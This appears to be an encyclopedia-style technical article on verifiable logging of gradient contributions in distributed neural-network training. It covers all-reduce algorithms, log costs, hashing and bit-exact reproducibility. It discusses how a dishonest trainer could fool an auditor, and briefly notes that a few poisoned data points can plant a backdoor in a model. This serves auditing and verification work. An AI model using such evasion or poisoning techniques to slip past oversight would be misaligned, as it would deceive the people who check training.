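# Verifiable logging of gradient contributions in distributed training

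## Workers, gradients and the questions an auditor asks

Verifiable logging of gradient contributions is a family of methods for recording what each processor did during neural network training, in a form that an outsider can check. Training a large model uses hundreds or thousands of processors at once. Each processor uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, which describes how the model should change, and the system combines these gradients into one update. The combined update does not preserve the individual gradients, so someone who has only the finished model has no direct way to tell which data shaped it, or whether a processor did something other than what its owner claimed.

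The trainer runs the training and makes claims about the data, code and amount of computing used. The auditor, who might be a regulator, a customer or a rival laboratory, checks those claims without relying on the trainer's word. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) examines the case with the highest stakes, in which governments want to enforce rules on large training runs, including runs in other countries.

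### One training step

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats a short routine that changes the weights slightly each time. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report 80,957 repetitions for a language model with 1.61 billion weights.

Each step starts with a batch, a small sample of the training data. The model processes the batch (the forward pass), and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Last, the optimizer moves every weight a small distance against its gradient. With θ for the weights, B for the batch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, the simplest version is

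g = ∇L(θ; B),  θ ← θ − ηg

For example, a weight might have the value 0.500 and a gradient of 0.4. Because the gradient is positive, raising the weight would raise the loss, so the update lowers the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0.500 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.460.

Large runs mostly use Adam or a related optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Donaghy and colleagues set the first average to retain 90% of its old value at each step, so a gradient still has about half its original influence on that average seven steps later. Later weights therefore depend on the optimizer's stored averages as well as on the current weights, and a trainer could evade an auditor who checks only the weights by tampering with the averages.

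### Splitting the batch

The main phase of the OPEN-1B run used 1,152 text sequences per step, or about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is near the low end of the 4 to 60 million that Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives as typical. No single processor has enough memory to handle that many tokens at once.

The usual remedy is data parallelism. Every worker holds the same weights and takes a different share of the batch. With eight workers, worker r computes a gradient g_r on its own share, and that gradient is its gradient contribution for the step. The workers then average their contributions through an exchange known as all-reduce, and all of them apply the same result:

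g = (1/N) Σ g_r,  θ ← θ − ηg,  with N = 8

Since everyone starts from the same weights and applies the same g, the eight copies stay in step.

Averaging the workers' gradients gives the same result as computing the gradient of the whole batch on one processor, at least in exact arithmetic. The loss over a batch is a mean over its examples, the means of equal-sized shares average to the overall mean, and the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this on a toy model with four shares. If the shares differ in size, a plain average gives too much influence to the examples in the small shares. The trainer then has to weight each contribution by the size of its share, and an auditor needs to know the weights.

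Workers usually split their share of the batch further. Each GPU in the OPEN-1B run could handle only 4 sequences at a time, so it processed six of these micro-batches one after another and averaged their gradients before exchanging anything. Across 48 GPUs, this made 48 × 4 × 6 = 1,152 sequences per update. Each GPU's contribution therefore combined six smaller gradients, and the final update combined 288. Swapping a single micro-batch moves the update by 1/288 of the difference between the old and new micro-batch gradients.

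### When one worker's gradient is hard to find

One processor can hold a complete gradient for a small model, but usually not for a large one, because a gradient is as large as the model. *The Big Send-off* (2025) puts the gradient at 4 GB per step for a model with a billion weights, and the optimizer's values take up even more memory. Engineers therefore split the model as well as the data, and what counts as a contribution depends on how they do it.

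Sharded training splits the optimizer's values, and often the gradients and weights too, across the workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data, but it sends off the pieces as it computes them and keeps only one slice of the total, so its full contribution may never be in memory at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, which leaves each GPU with the gradient for its part of a layer. Pipeline parallelism puts the layers on different GPUs, and the gradient for the early layers depends on values passed back from the later ones. Expert parallelism, the most awkward of these, applies to models that route each token to one of several sub-networks, or experts, on different GPUs. An expert's gradient comes from the tokens routed to it, which can belong to several workers' shares of the data.

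Real runs combine these methods. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a run with tensor, data, pipeline and expert parallelism. The run in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, so each complete gradient required at least 16 GPUs. That run also grew from 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs partway through. The practical solution is to let "worker" mean a group of processors that acts as a unit. The formula then still holds, but a record kept per group cannot show which GPU in the group went wrong. If the number of workers changes during the run, the record must also state how many contributions each step should have had.

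A worker can also send something different from the gradient it computes. *NEURON-Fabric* (Wang, Huang and Lung, 2026) reduces network traffic by sending little more than the sign of each gradient value for some parts of the model. An auditor of such a run needs to know whether an entry in the record describes the gradient before or after compression.

### The test case

Eight workers train a model together. At one step worker 5 computes its gradient on a batch that it did not declare, and reports that it used the declared one. The other seven do as they should. For a single weight, the contributions might look like this:

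| Worker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the declared batches | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| As it happened | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The average moves by the change in worker 5's contribution divided by the number of workers, here −0.8 / 8 = −0.1. The weight from the earlier example therefore ends the step at 0.470 instead of the correct 0.460. Every other weight in the model is also wrong, by differing amounts.

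An average of 0.30 does not look odd. Endless combinations of eight numbers produce it, so someone who sees only the average cannot recover the −0.4. More workers make the shift smaller, but small changes can still do harm. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The motive could also be more ordinary. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider a researcher who secretly trains on the test questions and then reports a good score.

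### Five audit questions

For any contribution, and for the step it belongs to, an auditor can ask five things:

1. Origin: who computed this contribution?
2. Inputs: from which weights and which data?
3. Computation: is it the right gradient for those inputs?
4. Aggregation: is the sum of the contributions right?
5. Completeness: did anything enter the run that has no entry in the record?

In the test case, the lie is about the inputs. The origin is correct, since the −0.4 came from worker 5, and so is the aggregation, since the eight numbers in the second row average to 0.30.

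Worker 5 computed its gradient of −0.4 correctly, but from a different batch than the one it declared. An auditor who recomputes the gradient from the declared batch gets 0.4 and can see the mismatch if the record includes worker 5's own contribution. If the record holds only the average, the auditor must recompute all eight contributions to find that the average should be 0.40 rather than 0.30, and still cannot tell which worker is responsible. This is a large part of the case for recording each contribution separately.

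"Inputs" covers more than the batch. For example, a worker could compute on weights that are a step out of date. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training by partial recomputation, uses a declared procedure that fixes the order of the batches, the optimizer, the update rule, the randomness and the numerical settings, but it leaves attacks on the optimizer's stored values out of scope. Liu and Sharma cover those values by tying together, in each update record, fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer values before and after the step.

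Aggregation can fail even when all eight workers are honest. Suppose the network drops worker 3's contribution and the software still divides by eight. In the first row of the table, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.35, even though every individual gradient is correct.

Completeness differs in kind from the other four because a log can fail it even when every entry is true. Strictly, the test case is also incomplete, since the undeclared batch has no entry, but it contains a false entry that the auditor can test. The harder cases have no false entry. A ninth machine could add a contribution that nobody logged, or the trainer could make an extra update between two recorded steps. The trainer could also do a whole second run on chips the auditor does not know about. The auditor cannot find that run by examining the log, which is why Shavit's proposal also tracks the supply of chips.

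### Records, proofs and published code

Nearly every scheme for answering these questions uses two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, yields 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, a file that differs by one bit gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Someone who publishes a file's hash therefore has no practical way to substitute another file later, and the hash doesn't disclose the file. This is the idea behind a commitment. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. In one version of Shavit's design, a chip hashes the weights in its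 memory at random moments and signs the result. Neither tool guarantees that a signed statement is true, since worker 5 can hash the declared batch, sign the hash with its own key, and then compute on different data.

Hence the difference between logging and verifying. Logging means keeping a record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a fairly typical one, a ledger whose entry for a step lists the documents in the batch and a commitment to the new weights. Each entry also feeds into a running hash:

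h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

where ‖ means "joined to". If the trainer later edits entry 400, the hash at step 400 and all those after it change, and anyone who kept a copy of the final hash will notice. An entry that was false on the day the trainer wrote it passes this check perfectly well. The design makes no attempt to prove the gradient steps correct.

Verifying a record means showing that it is true, which requires something beyond the record itself: a second party who recomputes part of the work (replay), a mathematical proof, or hardware that the trainer cannot easily subvert. Keeping more data does not remove that need, and the storage required quickly becomes large. Storing every contribution from the OPEN-1B run at four bytes per value would take about 25 petabytes (48 workers, 80,957 steps, 6.4 GB per contribution). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) rules out keeping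 an even fuller record, with the gradients and intermediate values of every layer at every step, because the resources needed grow with the number of layers times the number of steps.

Publishing the code and data doesn't prove how a model was trained, though people often assume it does. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain that two runs with identical code and data can produce different weights, mostly because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. An outsider who repeats the training and gets a different model therefore learns very little, and a dishonest trainer can pass off deliberate changes as harmless differences. Donaghy and colleagues raise the same problem with today's open-source language models, and they built OPEN-1B so that a repeat on different hardware would match bit for bit.

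### Three kinds of trainer

How much each question matters depends on whom the auditor is dealing with.

The mildest case is an honest trainer whose computation is faulty. In an earlier attempt at OPEN-1B, a routine in the backward pass returned zeros for one part of the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. The team noticed the gradients slowly growing from about 116 billion tokens onward and traced the growth to the routine. An auditor who replayed those steps with the same code would have got the same zeros, and every check would have passed. The computation question is therefore ambiguous, because replay establishes that the trainer ran the declared program but not that the program computes the intended gradient.

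A second kind is the single company that an outside auditor distrusts. Shavit models it as a "covert adversary", one that gains from breaking the rules but does so only if it can still appear compliant. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer fully controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but cannot break hashes or signatures. Their working system also relies on a deliberately scrambled program that measures the rest of the software. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate or extract this program, or alter it without spoiling the record. Aguirre and Millet add that competitive pressure and messy experimental work can lead a company to under-report how much training went into a model, even without malice. Here one company owns all eight workers and holds their signing keys. A valid signature from worker 5 then shows only that the company stands behind the entry, so checking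 origin is much less useful unless the keys sit in hardware that the company cannot access. Completeness becomes the hard question, because the company also decides which machines to tell the auditor about.

The third kind is a group of workers who distrust each other, say eight organisations that pool their machines to train a shared model. Each is the trainer for its own contribution and an auditor of the other seven. Origin is especially important here because it determines which organisation is responsible for the −0.4. Inputs are harder to check than in a company's data centre. Worker 5's batch may be private, which is perhaps why the group left the data where it was, and then the other seven can't simply ask to see the batch and recompute the gradient.

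## How gradients are summed across workers

An auditor who wants to know what worker 5 contributed must examine its gradient before it is averaged with the other seven. Engineers choose among several averaging methods for speed, but the choice also determines where worker 5 sends its gradient and how much of it goes to each destination.

In the most direct method, each of N workers sends its whole gradient to all the others and then sums all N gradients itself. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline. If a gradient takes up S bytes, each worker sends (N − 1)S bytes, which is 7S for eight workers and 999S for a thousand. This would be convenient for an auditor because every worker has every raw contribution and could keep a copy, but it creates far too much traffic for a large run.

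In practice, training runs sum gradients using a library of collective operations, in which a whole group of workers exchanges data together. On NVIDIA hardware, that library is usually NCCL. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025) describes step by step how version 2.19 moves the data.

### The ring

Ring all-reduce arranges the workers in a circle, and each worker sends only to the next one. Every worker first cuts its gradient into N slices. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, partial sums travel round the circle and each worker adds its own numbers to them, until every worker holds the finished total for one slice. In the second phase, all-gather, the finished slices travel round the circle unchanged until every worker has all of them.

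Take four workers whose gradients have four numbers each, so that a slice is a single number:

| Worker | Slice A | Slice B | Slice C | Slice D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

Slice A starts at worker 1, which sends its 3 to worker 2. Worker 2 adds its own 2 and sends 5 to worker 3, which adds 1 and sends 6 to worker 4. Worker 4 adds 4 and has the total, 10. The other slices make the same journey at the same time from different starting points. These are all the messages:

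| Link | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Hop 5 | Hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | A: 3 | D: 9 | C: 12 | B: 11 | A: 10 | D: 16 |
| 2 → 3 | B: 5 | A: 5 | D: 12 | C: 13 | B: 11 | A: 10 |
| 3 → 4 | C: 6 | B: 7 | A: 6 | D: 16 | C: 13 | B: 11 |
| 4 → 1 | D: 7 | C: 8 | B: 10 | A: 10 | D: 16 | C: 13 |

Hops 1 to 3 are the reduce-scatter, and from hop 4 onward the links carry only finished totals.

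In each phase a worker sends N − 1 slices of S/N bytes, so the whole exchange costs it

2(N − 1)/N · S bytes, in 2(N − 1) hops.

That makes 1.5S for the four workers here, 1.75S for eight, and just under 2S for a thousand. The volume per worker hardly grows with the size of the group, which is the ring's great attraction. The number of hops does grow, from 14 for eight workers to 1,998 for a thousand. (Hu and colleagues list 2N − 1 steps per worker, one more than the number of hops, because the first step only sends and the last only receives.)

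### What a neighbour receives and what an observer can recover

Worker 2 receives only one raw number from worker 1, the 3 in slice A. Slice D arrives as 9, the sum from workers 4 and 1; slice C as 12, the sum from three workers; and slice B as a finished total. Each worker therefore receives a quarter of the previous worker's raw gradient in a ring of four, and a thousandth in a ring of a thousand. At the end every worker has the totals, (10, 11, 13, 16). The partial sums are lost unless someone has added code to save them, because NCCL receives a slice, adds to it and forwards the result in a single operation, using small buffers that it soon overwrites.

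Someone who copies the traffic in transit can recover a worker's gradient by subtracting what enters the worker from what leaves it. Slice D enters worker 1 as 7 and leaves as 9, so worker 1 added 2. Slice C goes from 8 to 12, so it added 4, and slice B goes from 10 to 11, so it added 1. Worker 1 sends slice A raw, as 3. Its complete gradient is therefore (3, 1, 4, 2), recovered from only the two links on either side of it. An observer of every link can do the same for all four workers, and so could workers 4 and 2 if they pooled their messages.

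In the test case, suppose the weight from the earlier table lies in a slice that starts at worker 1. The partial sum enters worker 5 as 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4. It would leave as 1.8 if worker 5 had used the declared batch, but it leaves as 1.0. Worker 6 receives the 1.0 and cannot tell that anything is wrong. An observer with the messages entering and leaving worker 5 can subtract one from the other to get its contribution of −0.4, which an auditor can then check against the declared batch.

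With real gradients, the subtraction is only approximate because the worker rounds after each addition. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan et al., 2026) reports that most communication during training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant bits. Between 256 and 512, the nearest BF16 values are 2 apart. A worker that adds 0.4 to a partial sum of 256 therefore sends on 256, and the observer concludes that the worker added nothing. The error tends to be worse late in the ring, where the partial sums are larger. Because of the rounding, a hash of the recovered gradient will generally not match a hash of the original.

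*Quantum ring all-reduce* (Gragera Garcés and Pira, 2026) proves that no conventional (non-quantum) protocol can guarantee that gradients stay hidden from an observer who reads every channel, if the workers begin with no shared secrets. The proof takes the case where all workers but one contribute zero, so anyone who learns the average also learns the remaining gradient. If the messages hid that gradient from the observer, two workers could use them to agree on a secret key in public, which is impossible against an observer with unlimited computing power. Ordinary encryption assumes that the observer's computing power is limited, so the theorem does not rule it out. However, encrypting the links would also prevent an auditor who records traffic on the cables from reading the gradients, unless the auditor has the keys.

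### Trees and recursive doubling

Every hop costs a fixed delay on top of the time needed to move the data. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) models the time for a ring that spans several machines as

T = 2(N − 1)α + 2(N − 1)/N · S/β

where α is the delay per hop and β the bandwidth in bytes per second. Take 16 workers and a bandwidth of 25 GB per second, the speed of the network links in Hu and colleagues' benchmarks. They put the delay per hop at about 6 microseconds with NCCL's settings for large messages and about 1 microsecond with its settings for small ones. A gigabyte then needs 75 milliseconds of transfer, and the 30 hops add only about 0.2. For a message of 64 kilobytes the transfer needs 5 microseconds at full speed, while the hops take 30.

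Small messages therefore finish sooner with fewer hops. In a tree all-reduce, partial sums move up from the leaves to a root and the total comes back down, which takes about 2 log₂ N hops. Each of the N − 1 connections carries S bytes up and S bytes down, so workers send the same amount on average as in the ring. The load is uneven, though, because a leaf sends S bytes while a worker with a parent and two children sends 3S. NCCL balances the load by running two trees at once, arranged so that no machine is an inner node in both.

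Inside a single machine, NCCL's tree reduces to a chain. *Snoopie* (2026), a profiler that records how many bytes each GPU sends to each of the others, shows this in its measurements. With eight GPUs, the two at the ends of the chain move about half as much data as those in the middle, whereas in a ring all eight move nearly the same amount. Byte counts alone can therefore indicate which algorithm ran. NCCL chooses the algorithm at runtime, and the choice determines what data each worker receives. A leaf in a tree sends its entire raw gradient to its parent, while a worker in a ring sends only one slice of its raw gradient.

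Recursive doubling needs even fewer hops. At the first hop, worker 1 swaps its whole gradient with worker 2, and worker 3 with worker 4. Workers 1 and 2 both get the sum (5, 6, 5, 5), and workers 3 and 4 get (5, 5, 8, 11). At the second hop, worker 1 swaps sums with worker 3, and worker 2 with worker 4, so all four get the total (10, 11, 13, 16). Each hop doubles the number of workers included in each sum, so log₂ N hops are enough. But each worker sends all S bytes at every hop, for a total of S · log₂ N, or about 10S for a thousand workers. Each worker's first partner also receives its complete raw gradient.

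Donaghy and colleagues used recursive doubling to sum gradients between machines in the OPEN-1B run because it fixes the order of the additions, which an auditor needs in order to repeat the sum exactly. With 804 MB per GPU, recursive doubling took 548 milliseconds on two machines and 1,218 on four, while NCCL took 485 and 767. The run used six machines, which is not a power of two, so the method needed extra hops to include the remaining two. This raised its time to 2,824 milliseconds, compared with 798 for NCCL.

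An all-reduce can in principle combine the ring's low volume with a tree's few hops. Träff (2024), in *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms*, gives a reduce-scatter that needs only log₂ N rounds (rounded up), with each worker sending N − 1 slices, as in a ring. A matching all-gather completes the all-reduce. For large messages, however, the ring has tended to perform better in practice because it keeps every link busy. It outperformed the tree at both 50 and 512 MiB in a test for *SpCCL* (2026), and Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their benchmarks. Gradients are large, so an auditor will probably encounter the ring. NCCL long offered only the ring for reduce-scatter, but Jeaugey (2025), in *PAT*, describes a tree-based alternative that NVIDIA has since added.

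### Sums inside the network

The switches that connect the workers can also sum the gradients. Each worker sends its gradient once, each switch sums what it receives from below and passes the result up, and the top switch sends the total back down. Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Network Collective Operations* that, for a gradient of S bytes, each worker then sends S bytes and receives S bytes, about half of what a ring requires.

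*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) describes NVLink SHARP, NVIDIA's version for GPUs within one server, in which each sum returns to one GPU before reaching the others. The GPUs first wait until all the data are ready. Each GPU then requests one slice, and the switch collects that slice from all the GPUs, adds the values and returns the sum. The GPU broadcasts the finished slice to the others, and all the GPUs wait again until everything has arrived. Each GPU therefore sends S bytes plus one extra slice, or 1.125S for eight GPUs, compared with 1.75S in a ring.

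An auditor can record a worker's whole raw gradient on that worker's own cable, without needing subtraction or losing anything to rounding. But the switch that adds the gradients holds the partial results only briefly, and no other worker receives a raw slice that could serve as a second record.

| Method | Bytes each worker sends | Hops | With N = 8 | Who receives a raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
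| All to all others | (N − 1)S | 1 | 7S, 1 hop | every worker, whole |
| Ring | 2(N − 1)/N · S | 2(N − 1) | 1.75S, 14 hops | next worker, one slice |
| Tree | 2(N − 1)/N · S on average | about 2 log₂ N | 1.75S, 6 hops | a leaf's parent, whole |
| Recursive doubling | S · log₂ N | log₂ N | 3S, 3 hops | first partner, whole |
| Switches | about S | up and down the switch tree | S, 2 hops with one switch | the switch, whole |

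It is unclear how common summation in switches will become. UALink, a standard for connecting accelerators, makes it optional, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026). Hoefler and colleagues see several obstacles, the most basic of which is precision. Adding many 8-bit numbers takes more than 8 bits for the intermediate sums, but if switches pass these wider numbers to each other, much of the traffic reduction is lost. Some newer formats give a block of small integers, for example 16 of them, one shared scale factor, and a switch would need special circuits to add such blocks. New formats also appear faster than network companies design chips.

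### What a full log would cost

The individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum, so the obvious remedy is to store them all before summing. The figures below are for an imaginary run with a trillion parameters, 2 bytes per gradient value, 1,000 data-parallel workers and 100,000 steps.

| What the trainer stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One contribution | 10¹² × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
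| All contributions for one step | × 1,000 workers | 2 PB |
| All contributions for the run | × 100,000 steps | 200 EB |
| A 32-byte hash of each contribution | 10⁸ × 32 bytes | 3.2 GB |

At about 2 PB per step, the trainer would have to write 200 TB every second if a step took ten seconds. Recording the ring's messages instead would not reduce the volume, because the reduce-scatter phase alone moves (N − 1)S bytes, which is also about 2 PB per step.

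The hashes would take up 3.2 GB, compared with 200 EB for the gradients. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a gradient that somebody later produces or recomputes. But an auditor can't check an average by adding ordinary hashes together, so the hashes don't replace the gradients for every purpose.

Hashing also takes time, since a processor has to read every byte. In the OPEN-1B run, it added about 6 seconds to each step however many machines were used. As Donaghy and colleagues added machines, the rest of the step got faster, so hashing's share of the time rose from 4.9% on one machine to 21.4% on six. They attribute the added time to copying data from GPU memory to the host computer, and expect that hashing on the GPU would remove nearly all of it. Their hash covers each GPU's data, weights, optimizer values and "gradient shards". In sharded training, a gradient shard is normally a slice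 of the summed gradient, in which case the hash covers the combined gradient and an auditor has to recompute the individual contributions.

### When there is a gradient to record

The backward pass computes gradients one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. Wang and colleagues explain that PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, groups gradients into buckets so that it can send the finished ones during the rest of the backward pass. The average may therefore replace the last layer's gradient before the first layer's has been computed. A logger has to record each bucket after its computation ends and before its reduction begins. PyTorch lets programmers run their own code at that point, which Wang and colleagues use to compress gradients and a logger could use to compute hashes.

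Hashing each bucket separately makes the log longer. With buckets of 1 GB, each contribution in the imaginary run fills 2,000 of them, so the hashes grow from 3.2 GB to 6.4 TB. The record also has to state which weights went into which bucket, because PyTorch groups them for speed and one bucket can contain weights from quite different parts of the model. NCCL then splits each operation across parallel channels, and for large messages each channel processes its share in pieces of up to 512 KiB. A recording from the network consists of these pieces, and an auditor who does not know the layout can learn little from them.

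When a worker combines the gradients of several micro-batches before the exchange, as in the OPEN-1B run, a hash of the bucket cannot be used to check the gradient of any single micro-batch. Some systems synchronise only once in hundreds of steps, so their workers exchange an accumulated change in the weights.

Sharded training performs only the first half of the ring all-reduce, the reduce-scatter. Each worker updates only the weights that correspond to its slice of the averaged gradient, and the workers then exchange weights instead of gradients, once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. No worker holds the full average, so an auditor must collect all the slices to check it. OPEN-1B combined the two approaches, with a reduce-scatter among the eight GPUs in each machine and an all-reduce between machines. The cables between its machines carried sums over eight GPUs, so a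 recording of that traffic could not have isolated any one GPU's gradient.

A reduce-scatter is much easier to audit when each worker sends each raw slice of its gradient directly to the worker that will own that slice, and the owner does the adding. A worker sends (N − 1)/N · S bytes, the same as in the first phase of a ring. OPEN-1B did this within each machine to keep the order of the additions fixed. Lin and colleagues do it because their library compresses the gradients, and in a ring every worker would have to decompress a slice before adding to it. In both cases the owner briefly holds its slice of every raw contribution. The owner can hash what it receives and the sender can hash what it sends, and the two hashes must match. Matching hashes prove little within a single company, but if eight organisations that distrust each other train together, worker 5 cannot log one gradient and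 send another without contradicting the other seven.

If gradients are compressed so that the receiver can restore them exactly, the record can describe them before or after compression, since each form determines the other. In typical training data, a few exponents (the part of a number that sets its rough size) account for nearly all the values. Lin and colleagues therefore give short codes to the seven most common exponents, which cuts a BF16 number from 16 bits to about 11 without losing information. On 64 GPUs, this made training 1.16 to 1.18 times as fast.

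Lossy compression, by contrast, discards information that an auditor may need. Sending only signs, as Wang and colleagues do for parts of a model, would shrink the 200 EB to 12.5 EB, which is still impractical. Worker 5's −0.4 becomes a minus where the declared batch would have given a plus, so the swap still shows. But if the undeclared batch had given 0.1, worker 5 would have sent the same plus as for 0.4, and no record of the compressed gradient could reveal the difference at this weight. Wang and colleagues also found that using such formats constantly can ruin a model's accuracy, so their system switches between signs and full-precision numbers during the run, sometimes within a single bucket, and logs each choice. An auditor needs that log to know whether a recomputed gradient should match a number or only its sign.

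## Making the sum repeatable to the last bit

A replay on another machine rarely matches the original run exactly, because the two machines round differently. This hardly matters in the test case, because rounding can't turn 0.4 into −0.4. But a worker that swapped only a few examples would move the gradient much less, and the trainer could blame the difference on rounding. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the trainer can no longer blame rounding, because any mismatch means that the replay and the original run computed different things.

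A computation is deterministic if it returns the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns the same bits on different hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a laptop CPU. A deterministic run can still give different bits on another model of GPU.

Bit-exact results require a fixed setup, even on one kind of hardware. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), trained language models gave identical outputs in repeated runs when the GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication stayed the same. An auditor therefore needs the trainer's type of GPU and an identical setup to check a deterministic run, but can check a bitwise reproducible run on any hardware that the software supports.

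### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three. It adds 1000 and 4, gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000,  1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

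Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit numbers, where (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes to 0 but 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes to 10⁻⁶.

A ring all-reduce has this problem. Suppose three workers contribute 1000, 4 and 4 for some weight. The total is 1000 if the weight lies in a slice that starts at worker 1, but 1010 if the slice starts at worker 2, because the two 4s are then added first. Changing the number of workers moves the borders between slices, and NCCL may also switch from a ring to a tree when the message size or the number of GPUs changes. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide therefore tells users to fix NCCL's algorithm to the ring for deterministic training.

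Long sums inside a single GPU have the same weakness, because the GPU splits them among its processing units. The fastest way to combine the parts is atomic addition, in which each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, so two runs on the same GPU can give different sums. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) identifies atomic addition as a frequent cause of nondeterminism in training.

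The differences can grow quickly. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and again on an NVIDIA GPU, using a 4-bit number format and the same starting weights and data. With ordinary software, the two losses on web text typically differed by 0.75%, and at one step by 13%. The 4-bit format makes the differences worse. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predictions in this format as in the 16-bit format BF16.

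### Other causes of different bits

Fixing the order of addition solves only part of the problem. OPEN-1B relies on the company Gensyn's RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that also addresses several other parts.

Many chips can compute a × b + c in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, at the end. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is exactly 1.0201. If results are rounded to three significant digits, a fused instruction that subtracts 1.02 returns 0.0001, while rounding the product first gives 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. Compilers fuse some of these operations and not others, and which ones they fuse varies by chip. RepOps always keeps the multiplication and addition separate.

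Floating-point formats represent values very close to zero as "subnormal" numbers, which have fewer significant digits and are slow to process. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on all hardware. Donaghy and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, in which every machine has to adopt the behaviour of the least capable one.

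Random numbers also differ between platforms, even from the same seed (the starting value of a random-number generator), because each platform has its own generator. On an NVIDIA GPU, they can also depend on how the program divides its work. RepOps calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the division of work has no effect. Fixing the seed is only a small part of making results repeatable. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* guide treats seeded repeatability and bitwise-deterministic operations as separate goals.

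Even the division at the end of an average can give different results on different devices. An ordinary processor divides and rounds the result, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. To three digits, 1/6 is 0.167, so 4 × 0.167 = 0.668, but 4/6 = 0.667. With eight workers the methods agree, because computers work in binary and can store 1/8 exactly. For most of the run, OPEN-1B averaged over six micro-batches and then over six machines, so the problem arose twice in each of those training steps. Its software avoids the mismatch by multiplying by the same stored reciprocal on every device.

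### How OPEN-1B fixes the order

Gensyn published OPEN-1B in September 2026 with its training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software for replaying any step on NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs or Apple computers. RepOps fixes the order of additions inside each device, but the data and the sums between GPUs have to be made repeatable separately.

With most data loaders, changing the number of workers also changes which examples go into which batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining one global sequence of data and then dividing it. Three random generators choose which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. All three start from constants of the run, such as its published seed. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of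 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs numbered from 0, window m goes to GPU m mod R, the remainder after dividing m by R. For example, windows 5, 13 and 21 go to GPU 5 if there are eight GPUs, and to GPU 1 if there are four.

In the test case, worker 5 would then not need to declare its batch, because anyone with the seed and the data could work out which windows it should have used.

Within each machine, the GPUs send their raw slices directly to the owners, so only the owner's additions need a fixed order. The owner always adds the eight slices in ascending order of GPU number. Donaghy and colleagues could not use NCCL's own reduce-scatter for this because its result was not bit-identical to the sum of the same slices on one device, although the two agreed to roughly one part in 10¹¹.

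Between machines, they use recursive doubling, which groups the gradients of four machines as

(g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)

Swapping the two numbers in a single addition never changes the result, so all four machines get the same bits.

A replay on one device has to reproduce this grouping. A simple running total computes ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ instead, which can make an honest trainer appear to have cheated. For example, if the four gradients are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each result is rounded to three significant digits, the running total stays at 1000, while the paired sum is 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

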